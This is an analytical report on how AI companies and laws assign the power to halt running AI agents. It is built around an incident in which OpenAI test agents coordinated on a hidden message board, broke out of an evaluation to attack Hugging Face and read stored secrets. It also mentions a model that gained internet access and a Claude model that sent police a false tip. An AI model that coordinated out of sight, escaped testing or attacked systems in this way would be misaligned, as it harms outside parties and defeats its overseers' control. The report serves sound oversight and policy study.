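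The transcripts were far too long for three people to read. Many ran to millions of tokens, the word fragments that models process. The investigators therefore had GPT-5.6 Sol do much of the reading, although it was one of the two models involved in the attack. Wijk and colleagues say that it made mistakes and that they cannot rule out deception. Their broad findings seem solid because they could check samples against the message board, but individual anecdotes deserve more caution.

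METR took no payment for the work, although the investigators used about $400,000 of free computing credits. OpenAI could remove non-public information from their report, but METR stated that OpenAI had removed nothing important to the conclusions except where the report notes it. OpenAI invited the investigators back twice and gave them more data when they pointed out gaps.

But their investigation adds little about OpenAI staff's decisions. OpenAI limited it to the period from 26 June to 13 July, which excluded the warning in May and the response on 19 July. Nearly all the transcripts came from 7 July or later. The investigators also agreed not to assess the safeguards, OpenAI's own investigation or its planned repairs. The public has only OpenAI's account of what the on-call staff knew on 27 June and who approved the restart.

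### The 30-minute rule and the other changes

OpenAI's new 30-minute alerts come from its chain-of-thought monitors. The most severe alerts, such as those for a breach of a critical security boundary, page responders at any hour. If they cannot establish within 30 minutes of the page that the alert is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity.

The pause is manual. The Next Web (2026) reported that the process "runs through people", and the closing sections of the technical report confirm this. Responders who are paged "have the option to end the relevant experiments", and their teams "are expected to pause" them if doubt remains. OpenAI was still working on software to end an evaluation if nobody answers, and described fully autonomous shutdown as a long-term goal.

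The two half-hours can add up to an hour between detection and pause. At the average pace of the Hugging Face attack, the agents would complete about 160 actions in that time.

The more important change is that an evaluation that sets off a severe alert should now stop unless someone can show that the alert is false, so it should stop when staff are unsure. On 27 June the evaluation continued because the on-call staff saw no need to stop it. The responders confirmed that the activity was real and apparently judged it acceptable. OpenAI doesn't say whether the new rule lets responders treat an alert as false when the activity is real but looks harmless. If it does, a similar team could reach the same conclusion in 20 minutes and leave the agents running.

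On 19 July the rule could have led responders to pause the agents before they read the stored secrets at 14:43. Responders would have had to pause them by 12:33 if paged immediately, or by 13:03 if the page had taken the full half-hour. However, it is uncertain whether the rule would cover that alert, which came from the cybersecurity tool, because OpenAI describes the rule as part of its chain-of-thought monitoring.

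OpenAI is also centralising its response to incidents. It had an AI Safety Incident Response Plan before July, but it now says harmful behaviour by agents did not always fit the usual categories of a safety or security incident. Additions to the plan are meant to define which behaviour staff must escalate, which teams must respond, and who may pause an activity, isolate a system or approve a restart. The table shows which warnings each change might have affected, though OpenAI does not draw these connections itself.

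| Change | Where it might have helped | What OpenAI has not published |
|---|---|---|
| Chain-of-thought monitoring of evaluations and training that use tools | 8 to 13 July | How often the monitors miss such behaviour |
| Round-the-clock pages and the 30-minute rule | 19 July, perhaps 27 June | Whether the rule covers alerts from other tools |
| Set triggers for escalation, including unauthorised contact between agents | Late May and 27 June | The level of severity for each behaviour |
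| Clearer rights to pause and restart | 27 June and the restart on 7 July | Who holds those rights |
| A tool that halts evaluations by workload, agent or type of test | 19 to 29 July | When it will be ready |

The monitoring requirement covers training and evaluations with tools for models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol. For Astra and similar models, it also covers all other use with tools. OpenAI says it eventually wants to monitor every workload in which a model has tools.

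Of the changes, the escalation triggers probably matter most for the first two warnings. The team in May and the responders in June saw the kind of communication that the new plan lists as a reason to escalate. With such a trigger, they would not have had to judge its importance themselves. The leaders who dealt with the outage on 5 July might then have known about the message board before they allowed the evaluations to resume.

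### Congress asks when OpenAI could have stopped the agents

On 31 July, Andy Ogles and Delia Ramirez, the Republican chairman and senior Democrat of a House cybersecurity subcommittee, wrote to OpenAI asking for a briefing. They expressed concern that OpenAI had apparently failed to detect and disrupt the agents' activity in real time (House Homeland Security Committee Democrats, 2026).

On 10 August, Representative Greg Casar and 28 other members of the House sent a letter with 23 questions (Casar, 2026). They asked when OpenAI could have halted the incident and what that would have required. They also asked which internal rules determined when staff had to escalate such an incident to the company's leaders, and whether staff had followed those rules. The technical report has enough information to answer much of the question about timing. On escalation, it mentions the existing response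 plan but not whether staff followed it in May and June.

OpenAI replied to the lawmakers on 31 August. It said it would monitor its agents' actions and tools more closely and had made it harder for models to reach the internet during safety tests, according to Reuters' *OpenAI Building 'Automated Shutdown' Capabilities For AI Tools, Letter To Lawmakers Says* (2026). It did not supply the logs the lawmakers had requested.

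Two days later Casar called the reply insufficient. He objected that giving investigators six days of supervised access was no substitute for publishing the logs, and that the dates OpenAI had set left out the events of May and the later compromise of its own systems. The objection about dates is strong, since they also excluded two of the four warnings. Casar also wrote that OpenAI had allowed evaluations to continue after both the 27 June and 5 July alerts. He is right about June, but less fair about July, when OpenAI took the compromised service offline and resumed its cybersecurity evaluations two days later.

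The criticism then spread to the Senate. On 9 September, Blumenthal (2026) wrote to OpenAI that new evidence suggested its agents had carried out a larger campaign than it had disclosed, and that he was troubled by reports that it had restricted independent auditing. Josh Hawley, a Republican senator, opened an investigation the same day. Deccan Chronicle's *OpenAI Faces US Senate Probe into Hugging Face Hack* reports that he accused OpenAI of redacting many important details and said it had been "reckless" to continue testing. He gave OpenAI until 1 October to answer 16 questions.

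A spokesperson told CyberScoop that OpenAI had investigated extensively and published a detailed report on what happened, what it had learned and how it was strengthening its practices. The statement is true but does not address the charge of recklessness.

The charge is fairest for 27 June, when the people who advised against a stop knew about the message board. It is less fair for the restart if, as OpenAI says, the leaders responsible did not know about the board. In that case, the company failed to get information it already had to those leaders. The Next Web's *A Republican senator is now investigating OpenAI over the Hugging Face incident* identifies questions that would help to settle whether the charge is fair: why the evaluations restarted, who authorised the restart, and where the team's observation in May went, if anywhere.

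### What carries over to production

The agents attacked Hugging Face during testing, with safeguards switched off, so the incident is weak evidence of how often a production agent would do something similar. In OpenAI's measurements during ExploitGym, the rate at which a model compromised outside systems fell more than a hundredfold when the model had the standing instructions and surrounding software that ChatGPT uses in production. In early experiments, the automatic reviewer that OpenAI offers with its coding product would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each run tested.

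These are OpenAI's own results, and they may not predict how a large group of agents behaves. Nearly all of the agents active on the message board joined the attack once others had found a way in, so a hundredfold drop would not necessarily have reduced the 700 attackers to about seven, as it would have if each agent had decided independently. The safeguards might have prevented the attack entirely by stopping the few agents that started it, or a single agent that slipped through might have drawn in many others with its messages.

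The test was also unusual in other ways. ExploitGym's 898 tasks included 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved, and some of those may be impossible. Those 198 made up 93 per cent of the tasks that agents discussed on the board. OpenAI had also allowed some agents far more reasoning than its customers can buy, and agents that reasoned for longer were more likely to find the board. A production agent will sometimes face an impossible task, such as when a customer of the furniture retailer demands a refund for an order that is no longer in the database. The agent should be able to pass the case to a clerk, and the retailer can limit how long it keeps trying.

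The mistakes people made could happen just as easily in production, because none of them depended on the safeguards being off. Suppose the retailer's on-call responder finds that refund agents are leaving notes for each other in the order system. She decides the notes are harmless and closes the alert. A week later the order system crashes under the agents' traffic. A different manager, who hasn't heard about the notes, has the system repaired, deletes thousands of strange entries and restarts the agents the next morning.

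## Who can order a stop inside the frontier AI companies?

OpenAI has not disclosed who decided to let the evaluation continue on 27 June or who approved the restart on 7 July. The leading AI developers publish frameworks that set out who reviews the risks of their models, but these mostly cover decisions made before an activity begins, such as whether to train a model further, use it internally or release it. They are much vaguer about who may interrupt an agent that is already running.

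The main documents are OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* and Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), whose current version, 3.4, took effect on 8 July. The table shows who holds which power at each company, including the staff who answer OpenAI's most urgent alerts, a role the company described in August.

| Body or officer | Answers to | Advises or decides | Who can overrule it | What its power covers |
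|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group | The company's leadership | Advises | The leadership | Safeguards for models in development and at release |
| OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee | The board, to which it belongs | Oversees the leadership and can delay a release | Presumably the full board | Releases |
| OpenAI's safety, security and research teams on call | Management | Decide whether to pause | Presumably executives | Research work that is running |
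| Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer, with the chief executive | Presumably the board | Decide together | The board, at least by changing the policy | Development and deployment |
| Anthropic's board and Long-Term Benefit Trust | Shareholders and the trust's own rules | Decide in one special case, otherwise receive reports | Nobody inside the company | Risk reports that rely on comparisons with competitors |

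### OpenAI: staff advise and leaders decide

OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group, made up of leaders from different departments, judges how dangerous a model is and recommends safeguards. If it recommended stronger isolation for a model in training, the chief executive could reject the recommendation and training would continue, unless the board's committee persuaded him to change his mind.

The group's advice covers development as well as launches. If a model reaches the "Critical" level of capability while still in development, the framework requires safeguards at that stage, whether or not OpenAI plans to release it. That is why OpenAI tightened its controls on Astra in August.

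Under OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, a companion document from May 2026, the company records why it considers a risk acceptable, drawing on the group's recommendations, and lists foreseeable conditions under which that reasoning would no longer hold. Those conditions could serve as grounds for a halt. If the furniture retailer had approved its refund agent on the condition that it could not send data outside the company, the responder who found addresses in a delivery firm's web form would know that the approval no longer applied, but she would still need the authority to stop the agent.

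The board's Safety and Security Committee has more formal power. According to OpenAI's *Paris summit update on voluntary commitments* (2025), the committee oversees major releases and may delay one until the company has resolved safety concerns. Zico Kolter, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University, chairs it. The Independent's *Who is Zico Kolter?* describes a panel of four people with authority to halt a release, but Kolter said more mildly that the committee can "request delays of model releases until certain mitigations are met".

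If the leadership can decline the committee's requests, the committee only gives advice, though an executive would find it hard to ignore. OpenAI's own description supports the stronger reading, that the committee can veto a release. An example could settle the matter, but Kolter declined to say whether the committee had ever halted a release or required changes to one, because its proceedings are confidential.

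The committee has some independence. Altman left it in 2024, and Kolter sits on the board of OpenAI's nonprofit parent but not on the board of the business. He can attend all meetings of the business's board and see what the board learns about safety decisions. According to OpenAI's *Update on safety and security practices*, the committee also receives reports on how models behave after release. It could learn from these that a model in use was doing harm, but these accounts describe only its power over releases. A board committee would also be slow to halt an agent overnight.

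Under OpenAI's governance framework, response teams investigate safety incidents in running systems and act to contain them if necessary. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) is more specific, naming the safety, security and research teams as those who apply the 30-minute rule. This is the clearest grant of stop authority to staff in any of these documents, although it covers research and not products.

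Including the research team helps because researchers know what a job is supposed to do and can quickly recognise a harmless alert. But they may also want the job to finish. The rule partly guards against this by making a pause the default, but OpenAI has not explained what happens if the security team wants to pause and the research team is sure that the alert is false.

In November OpenAI announced a faster way to carry out a halt, a central service called Control Room. Each research job registers with it and receives an identifier. Before a model produces any output for the job, the software that runs the model checks with Control Room that the job may continue. Once someone marks the job as stopped, its own program can keep running but gets nothing more from the model. *Stopped in 35 secs* (Raj, 2026) reports that this takes at most 35 seconds from the order, and that OpenAI's customer-facing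 systems have separate tools for taking a model down.

At the average pace of the Hugging Face attack, 35 seconds is enough time for one or two more actions. But the 35 seconds begin only after somebody decides to intervene, so Control Room does not shorten the time people spend noticing a problem and arguing about it.

It is also unclear who may give the order. ETV Bharat's *OpenAI Develops AI Kill Switch For Rogue Models* (2026) refers to "a person or monitoring system", and CIOL's *OpenAI Builds 35-Second Kill Switch for Risky AI Research* refers to a researcher. Neither explains whether a responder may stop a colleague's job without asking, or whether researchers may stop only their own jobs.

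### Anthropic: an officer who shares the decision

Anthropic gives one employee, the Responsible Scaling Officer, more formal power than OpenAI gives its advisory group. The officer approves decisions to develop or deploy models on the basis of the company's risk assessments, reviews major contracts and decides how to interpret the policy. The officer and the chief executive together make the final decision on whether a risk assessment is adequate and what the company may do as a result.

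The policy does not specify what happens if the two disagree. One reading is that both must approve, which would give the officer a veto. But the officer works for the chief executive, so in practice a determined chief executive could probably prevail, perhaps by replacing the officer. An officer who expected that might also avoid pressing a disagreement.

The board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body that elects some of Anthropic's directors, normally hear about the decision afterwards. They receive the risk report and the staff's comments on it. Anthropic needs their explicit approval only when its case for going ahead depends heavily on the argument that its own models add little to the risk that other companies already create. This extra check is sensible because a company under competitive pressure could easily convince itself of that argument. The trust can also demand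 an outside review of a risk report and must approve the reviewer.

These powers suit slow decisions. Anthropic publishes a risk report every three to six months, covering its released models and some that it uses only internally, including any it uses for large-scale autonomous research. When it finds that an internal model poses significantly greater risks of certain kinds than earlier ones, it must publish an analysis within 30 days. The policy gives nobody an express right to interrupt an agent already running, and it covers only catastrophic risks. The false homicide tip that a Claude model sent to the Philadelphia police would hardly count as one, so a responder who wanted to stop that agent would need authority from another source.

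Anthropic staff can report a suspected breach of the policy, anonymously if they wish, to the Responsible Scaling Officer or to at least one executive who does not report to the officer. If the complaint concerns the officer's conduct, at least one director receives it. The board receives a summary of all reports each quarter and hears promptly of any that Anthropic confirms and that involve a serious safety risk. Anthropic also promises to protect staff who make reports from retaliation. This is a fairly strong arrangement for an employee who believes the company approved a model improperly, but a report does not stop the model while Anthropic investigates.

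About once a year, an outside firm checks whether Anthropic followed the policy's main procedures, but not whether its decisions were good. Anthropic would pass even if the officer and the chief executive had approved something reckless, provided they followed procedures such as signing every report on time.

### The pledge to pause that Anthropic dropped

In its first policy, from September 2023, Anthropic committed to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of capability, according to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*. Version 3.0 of the policy, which took effect on 24 February 2026, dropped that commitment.

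Anthropic reasoned that the danger to society depends on every developer. If one company stopped while others carried on with weaker safeguards, the least careful companies would set the pace, and the one that stopped could no longer do safety research on the most advanced models. Anthropic therefore separated what it will do regardless of others from what it thinks the whole industry should do.

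The current version keeps two commitments to delay, both of which apply only to "highly capable" models. A model is highly capable if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at no more than five times their cost, or if the automation of research has plausibly doubled the pace of AI progress. In the policy's example of doubling, a year that would normally bring progress equivalent to a ninefold increase in computing power instead brings two years' worth, equivalent to an 81-fold increase.

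If Anthropic has such a model, or soon will, and has clear evidence that no competitor is close, it will delay development and deployment until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is under control. The delay ends early if Anthropic no longer believes it has a significant lead. Under the other commitment, if all competitors with such models can make strong safety arguments, Anthropic will delay until it matches them. If a competitor only adopts a better safeguard that Anthropic could copy at similar cost, Anthropic will try to match it but need not delay.

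So a rival's progress can end a delay even though the model is no safer. This weakens the position of assurance staff. Under the old policy, a safety researcher who thought the safeguards inadequate could point to a rule that required a pause, but now she usually has to persuade the officer and the chief executive that a pause is wise.

The loss is smaller than it looks, because Anthropic always judged for itself whether its safeguards were adequate and could rewrite the policy, as it did. Anthropic (2026) clarified in April that it remains free to pause whenever it sees fit, and the policy now adds that the company would "strongly consider" pausing in cases the commitments don't cover. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the blogger thezvi credits the new version for requiring senior people to approve big advances in capability, but concludes that the policy rests on trust because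 Anthropic can change its contents at any time.

### Google DeepMind, Microsoft and Meta

Under the frameworks that these three companies published in early 2025, senior people also made the final decisions. At Google DeepMind, internal councils reviewed and approved the plan for a model that had come close to a dangerous capability. At Microsoft, the executives in charge of the AI governance programme, or their delegates, decided whether to deploy a model. At Meta, a leadership team could approve a model, ask for more tests or require further safeguards. All three frameworks dealt more with developing and releasing models than with interrupting agents at work. Companies in this field revise their frameworks often, so these versions may not show who holds these powers in late 2026.

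Microsoft AI's draft code of conduct from September 2026 sets rules for models. According to Rosenbacke and colleagues, it bans a model from resisting shutdown, expanding its own task without permission, adopting goals that nobody gave it, or hiding its reasoning from human auditors. The last rule would help auditors, but none of these rules gives them, or anyone else at Microsoft, the authority to halt the model.

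### What the companies stopped in 2026, and who decided

The powers a company puts in writing may differ from the ones people use. The stops that OpenAI and Anthropic made in 2026 are some evidence of who decides in practice.

| When | What stopped | Kind of stop | Who gets the credit |
|---|---|---|---|
| July | OpenAI's research jobs in which its most advanced models could run code or use tools with internet access | Halt of running systems | The company |
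| From 23 July | Anthropic's external cyber evaluations | Halt of running systems | The company |
| Announced 18 August | Reinforcement learning on OpenAI's latest models intended for release, for two weeks | Training pause | The company |
| September | Training and evaluation of OpenAI's most capable models | Training pause | The company and its top executives |
| 28 September | GPT-6.1 Astra | Withheld release | Researchers who raised concerns |
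| Announced 30 November | Early training of Anthropic's next model, for at least six weeks | Training pause | The chief executive |
| Announced 30 November | Use of each newly trained Anthropic model for AI research, for 14 days | Withheld internal use | The chief executive |

**Halts of running systems** mostly followed the summer's break-ins. Right after the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI paused the research jobs in which its most advanced models could run code or reach the internet. It soon restored a limited, safer way to run code, then examined each job before letting it resume. A significant number were still paused in mid-August. OpenAI described these steps as the company's own and didn't say who ordered them, although its responders had begun stopping the ExploitGym runs a day before the pause. Anthropic stopped its cyber evaluations on the day it found possible internet access during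 a review.

OpenAI also paused an internally deployed long-horizon model, which is a model built to keep working on a task for a long time. An internally deployed model does real work for the company, so pausing it is closer to halting an agent in production than stopping an evaluation is. For models that customers were using, the clearest example is Anthropic's withdrawal of two Claude models in June, but the US government made that decision.

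Training pauses look more like decisions by senior leadership. In August, OpenAI stopped reinforcement learning for two weeks while it strengthened its research systems and tried to break into them itself. It also held back its largest planned run. Holding back a planned run is easier than interrupting one in progress, because no one has to bring unfinished work to a safe state and no team loses an experiment it has already started.

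The September pause began after a research model used a configuration mistake to gain limited access to the internet. A second model, which OpenAI uses to monitor models in training, detected this, according to The Insider's Russian report *OpenAI внедрила систему Control Room, которая за 35 секунд останавливает ИИ-модель*. The company as a whole takes credit for the pause. OpenAI said it would resume training only when it was confident it had additional safeguards. The Insider reports that training resumed on 1 October, with the models cut off from the internet. The pause lasted ten days at most.

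At Anthropic, Dario Amodei announced in an essay under his own name that pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, would move from November to January. According to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, he said that no particular incident had prompted the delay and that he would extend it if safety work had not progressed enough by January. He considers six weeks substantial because the leading US companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Anthropic is moving technical staff to safety and security projects during the delay, according to Scripps News.

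The 14-day waiting period is closer to a release veto. Anthropic will not use a newly trained model to research future models until the two weeks are over. This addresses one of the gaps in launch reviews by giving safety staff time to examine the model before it can influence its successors. The announcement does not specify whether staff can extend the waiting period if they find a problem late in it.

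**Withheld releases** include the one case in which staff clearly receive credit. Associated Press (2026) reported that OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra because of concerns its researchers had raised. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar". It had become more persistent in completing tasks, and OpenAI had to weigh that against unauthorised behaviour. The two are hard to separate because a persistent agent that finds one route blocked will try another, which is useful when a web page is down but dangerous when somebody has blocked the route on purpose.

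Even here, the researchers seem to have raised the concerns but not made the decision. Under the Safety Advisory Group process, staff are supposed to advise and leaders to agree. The episode is good evidence that OpenAI's leaders will sometimes accept unwelcome advice about a launch, but little evidence of whether a responder could have halted the same model if it had already been in use.

Scripps News also reports that Anthropic has paused the general release of new advanced models. But the Associated Press story about the same essay mentions only the training delay, and Scripps News notes that Anthropic has continued to release models in recent months. It seems safer not to count the reported pause as a separate stop.

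The pattern in the table may partly reflect how companies communicate. Executives announce decisions, and a press release that begins "we paused" may leave out an engineer who argued for the pause. Small halts by staff probably never become public. The record therefore can't establish that staff lack the power to order a stop, but GPT-6.1 Astra is the only case that gives outsiders evidence that they have any.

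### Do these stops prove that the process works?

The companies present the stops as evidence that they take safety seriously. In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, published on 30 November, Altman and the company's president, Greg Brockman, cite the September pause as a safety decision made "at a real competitive cost". Jain spoke of an extremely high bar for safety when explaining the decision on GPT-6.1 Astra. Amodei said that by delaying, his company was holding itself to a higher standard.

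Giving up weeks of training in a close race is harder than publishing a framework. Nine months after Anthropic dropped the pledge that might have required a delay, it chose to delay anyway, which suggests that a company can stop without a written rule. The stops ranged from single evaluations to a finished model, so they were not all reactions to one embarrassing event.

But a stop shows only that the people in charge wanted to stop. A process is tested harder when they would rather continue, as they presumably would have on 27 June. Rosenbacke and colleagues ask whether a decision to stop would hold if competitors carried on. Anthropic's policy is explicit that, for its most capable models, a delay lasts only as long as the company's lead. The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework also allows the company to adjust the safeguards it requires if another developer releases a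 similarly dangerous system without comparable ones. OpenAI's leaders complain that they make safety decisions without knowing whether other companies follow comparable standards, and they want shared limits so that cautious companies don't fall behind. That is reasonable, but it also implies that they may not always be willing to fall behind for the sake of caution.

Rosenbacke and colleagues propose that a company's answer to the question "who can say no?" should contain four things:

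- a named person who owns the decision, as opposed to a committee or a job title;
- the date on which the arrangement took effect, or will;
- a number that somebody else can check, such as how many decisions changed after a challenge;
- a stop that the company has used or tested under independent observation, or an honest statement that it has done neither.

In their view, an answer must include all of them to count. They require a number because a list of famous pauses leaves out challenges that never led to a pause. If staff challenged 200 decisions in a year and 30 of them changed, the company was listening long before anyone had to order a stop. A dramatic pause is less reassuring if nobody challenged any decisions that year.

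OpenAI's board committee does poorly on this test. It has a named chair and a founding date, but the power belongs to the committee. The number of times it has intervened is not public, and Kolter has refused to say whether it has ever used its power, so outsiders can't tell whether the stop has been tested. He may have a good reason, since news of a veto could reveal a weakness in an unreleased model. But a count without details, published a year later, would reveal very little. Rosenbacke and colleagues would similarly let a company withhold details for a stated reason and period, but require it to disclose that the decision exists.

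The public details about Control Room are more specific. It has a launch date and a maximum delay of 35 seconds, which an outsider could measure. But there is no public information on who is responsible for ordering a stop, and no public evidence that the system has been used. CIOL notes that OpenAI has not disclosed how often it has stopped a job this way, how many of those stops were false alarms, or any independent test of the system.

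Anthropic's policy is dated and identifies an officer, but only by title. It sets deadlines for reports but doesn't require a count of the decisions the officer refused or changed. The November delay comes closest to a full answer because it has a named person, a start, a planned end and an actual stop. It lasted six weeks, but its length doesn't show how well people can challenge a decision. No outsider appears to have observed how Anthropic decided on the delay.

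That near-pass exposes a weakness in the test, because the named person is the chief executive. A company in which only the chief executive could stop anything might meet all four requirements if he had once done so in front of a witness, even though its on-call responder would still have to reach him first. To show whether assurance staff have stop authority, the test would also need to establish the most junior position from which someone can order a halt without asking, and how large a halt that person can order.

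Rosenbacke and colleagues come close to this when they ask for the protection a Toyota worker has when he pulls the cord. They also want the company to record each important decision before acting on it, including who supplied the evidence, who objected, who decided and whether anyone could still undo it. Objectors' names would go to an independent supervisor, not the public, so that a junior employee could object without suffering for it. Such a record for 27 June would have shown whether the on-call staff at OpenAI made the decision or only advised on it.

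A company could answer the extra question without revealing anything about its models. It might report that, since 1 March, any of its 40 on-call responders has been able to stop any research job without anyone else's approval, and that they did so 212 times in six months. It might add that a named vice-president, who is responsible for the arrangement, reversed nine of those halts and gave written reasons. It might also report that an outside evaluator watched an unannounced drill on 14 May, in which the halt took four minutes and one agent kept running.

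## Which rules oblige a company to give its staff the power to stop?

Hardly any AI law requires a company to give its on-call responders the power to stop an AI system. The EU's AI Act comes closest, but the relevant duties don't apply until December 2027 at the earliest. US state laws require AI developers to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents, and some protect employees who raise the alarm, but they let each company decide who may halt a model. Drug factories, nuclear plants, offshore oil platforms and trading firms work under older and often more explicit rules. The important details in any of these rules are who holds the power, what triggers it, who may overrule it and what protects the person who uses it.

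### The EU AI Act: a stop function and someone to use it

The AI Act requires the provider, the company that develops an AI system or sells it under its own name, to build it so that people can stop it. The deployer, the company that uses the system, must appoint those people. Both duties apply only to "high-risk" systems. Some of these affect people's lives in areas listed in Annex III, such as hiring, credit and policing. Others are part of products covered by Annex I, such as lifts and toys.

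The furniture retailer's refund agent would probably not count as high-risk. If the retailer also bought an agent to sort applications for warehouse jobs, that agent would count, because Annex III covers recruitment.

Under Article 14(4)(e), the vendor must supply the recruitment agent in a form that lets the retailer's overseers intervene, or "interrupt the system through a 'stop' button or a similar procedure" that halts it in a safe state. The overseers must also be able to understand the agent's limits and reverse its individual decisions. The European Commission's *Article 14* requires all this only "as appropriate and proportionate", and it lets the vendor leave some safeguards for the deployer to put in place. A vendor might therefore argue that written instructions for disconnecting the agent are enough.

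The European Commission's *Article 26* requires the retailer, as the deployer, to assign oversight to people with "the necessary competence, training and authority, as well as the necessary support". The word "authority" is the closest the Act comes to requiring that staff have the power to stop a system, but the Act doesn't define how much authority is necessary.

Suppose the overseer notices on a Friday evening that the agent has rejected every applicant over fifty, but company policy allows her to stop it only with the consent of the human resources director, who is on a plane. It is debatable whether that policy breaks the law. Article 14 says an overseer must be able to interrupt the system, and Perez quotes an explanatory passage of the Act under which she should be able to decide "if, when and how to intervene", which she cannot do if she needs someone else's consent. However, Article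 26(3) preserves the deployer's freedom to organise its own resources when it carries out oversight. The reading that the policy is unlawful seems better, but the retailer could formally comply by naming the director as the overseer, even though nobody on duty that Friday could then stop the agent.

Article 26(5) puts a separate duty on the company as a whole. The retailer must suspend its use of the agent if it has reason to consider that using the agent as instructed may endanger health, safety or fundamental rights. It must also inform the regulator and the provider or distributor. This threshold is fairly low, since the retailer needs only a reason for suspicion, not proof. Perez objects that the company itself judges whether the threshold is met. The company also monitors the agent against the provider's instructions, and the Act gives it no independent means of finding risks that the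 provider missed.

The duty to build in a stop can also move to a company less able to carry it out. If the retailer puts its own name on the vendor's agent, it legally becomes the provider, although the vendor still runs the model. The vendor must then give the retailer information and reasonable technical access, but Perez points out that these duties are meant for certifying the system, not for stopping it.

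Neither article specifies who may overrule an overseer's halt. Overseers are also only partly protected. The Act applies the EU's general whistleblower directive to people who report breaches, so the directive would cover an overseer who reported that the agent had no stop function. But if she stopped the agent over a false alarm and the retailer lost a weekend's applications, neither article would prevent the retailer from punishing her.

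The Act originally set August 2026 as the start date for most high-risk duties, but a package of amendments called the Digital Omnibus on AI postponed them in July 2026. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 26*, the deployer's duties now apply from 2 December 2027 for Annex III systems and from 2 August 2028 for Annex I systems. The postponement also covers Article 14.

Even then, these duties will not cover the kind of work in which most of the 2026 incidents happened. The Act exempts research, testing and development done before a system goes on the market, and its high-risk list does not include cybersecurity evaluations inside an AI developer.

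For general-purpose models, such as those behind chatbots, the Act gives the power to a public authority, the European Commission. Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to require a provider to restrict, withdraw or recall such a model. It is unknown whether the Commission has used this power, because the EU's AI Office publishes nothing about it, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI tells House Democrats it is building automated shutdown capability* (2026). A provider that disobeys risks a fine of up to 3 per cent of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The fine gives the provider a strong reason to make sure it can withdraw a model, but it doesn't determine which employee may stop one before the Commission acts.

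### State laws: reports and protection, but no power to halt

California's SB 53 has applied to developers of the most capable models since January 2026. The larger ones must publish a safety framework and follow it. The framework must describe, among other things, how the company responds to critical safety incidents, how its internal governance ensures that it follows its own procedures, and how it manages catastrophic risks from models it uses internally. Because it covers internal use, SB 53 is more relevant to the events of 2026 than the EU's high-risk rules are. But a developer can satisfy the governance requirement with a committee that meets once a month.

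The law could still give a stop right some force indirectly, because a developer that breaks its own framework faces a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation. If the framework promised that any on-call responder could end any evaluation, and an executive prevented one from doing so, California's attorney general could sue. But the framework would have to contain that promise, and the developer could later remove it by publishing the change and a justification.

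Earlier drafts of SB 53 would have required annual outside audits from 2030, but the enacted version only requires developers to describe how they use outside assessors. Connecticut is trying a slightly stronger approach. From 2027 to 2030, the state may approve up to five independent organisations to verify that AI models meet risk standards, though participation is voluntary for developers.

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. In March 2026 the state replaced the act's original text with a version modelled largely on California's law. Both laws require developers to report critical safety incidents. These include cases in which a model, outside a test designed to provoke this, deceives its developer to get round controls or monitoring in a way that shows a materially greater catastrophic risk. Developers have 15 days to report in California and 72 hours in New York, or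 24 hours in either state if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury.

These deadlines apply to the report, so a developer could file on time while the model kept running. Perez finds that neither statute gives anyone authority to interrupt the model during or after such an incident. Neither statute specifies what the office that receives the report should do with it.

California gives employees who report danger more protection than New York does. A California developer may not retaliate against an employee responsible for safety who reports a specific and substantial danger arising from a catastrophic risk. The employee can report it to the attorney general, a federal authority or a superior. Large developers must also run an anonymous internal channel, keep the person who reported informed, and report to their officers and directors every quarter. Similar rules took effect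 in Connecticut on 1 October 2026. New York's RAISE Act has no such provision for AI staff.

These rules suit assurance staff well, but they cover only the most serious dangers. SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk as, roughly, the risk of a single incident causing more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than a billion dollars in damage. An employee who warned that a model was sending false tips to the police would have to rely on general employment law.

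Perez did not examine Illinois' SB 315, another state measure on frontier AI, so his conclusions do not settle whether it gives staff the power to halt AI operations.

### The Kill Switch Act and the White House Accord

The U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) would go further than the state laws, but it would give the power to order a halt to the federal government. Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced it on 23 July, two days after OpenAI disclosed that its agents had escaped a test. The sponsors' copy is dated 13 July, so the bill was not simply a reaction to that news.

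The bill covers companies that offer an AI system to others, earn at least $500 million a year from it and used more than $100 million worth of computing power to develop it. Such a company would have to be able to:

- stop the model from producing output;
- end users' access to it;
- suspend a particular account or pattern of use;
- shut the system down.

The Secretary of Homeland Security could order any of these after a "covered incident". Covered incidents include unintended conduct that kills at least ten people or does at least $100 million of damage, a system that hides its actions from a monitor, and a loss of control. The company would have to preserve the model's weights and its records, and confirm that it had obeyed. It could ask for reconsideration within 48 hours, but the order would stay in force while it waited, and disobeying could cost it up to $20 million a day.

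A company could comply with all of this and still let only its chief executive use the switch. The bill might help staff a little, because its covered incidents include "sabotage of, or interference with, a lawful instruction to shut down" the technology, and the wording is not limited to sabotage by the AI. An executive who blocked a responder's halt could conceivably cause a covered incident, but only if the responder's instruction was "lawful", and the bill does not define who may give a lawful instruction.

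The bill also excludes anything that happens during structured testing. OpenAI could argue that the attack on Hugging Face falls outside the definition because it began in a structured test, even though it did real damage. The bill was still in committee in early September. California came close to a similar requirement in 2024 with SB 1047, which the governor vetoed. It would have required developers to be able to carry out a full shutdown and to state in advance when they would do so.

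Reuters' *White House monitors OpenAI's 'rogue' AI incident, lawmakers propose 'kill switch'* (2026) reports that on the day the Kill Switch Act appeared, six House members from both parties proposed mandatory security audits for the most powerful models. The Commerce Department would accredit the auditors. An auditor might find that nobody on the night shift could stop a model, but the proposal as Reuters describes it covers security checks, not who may order a halt.

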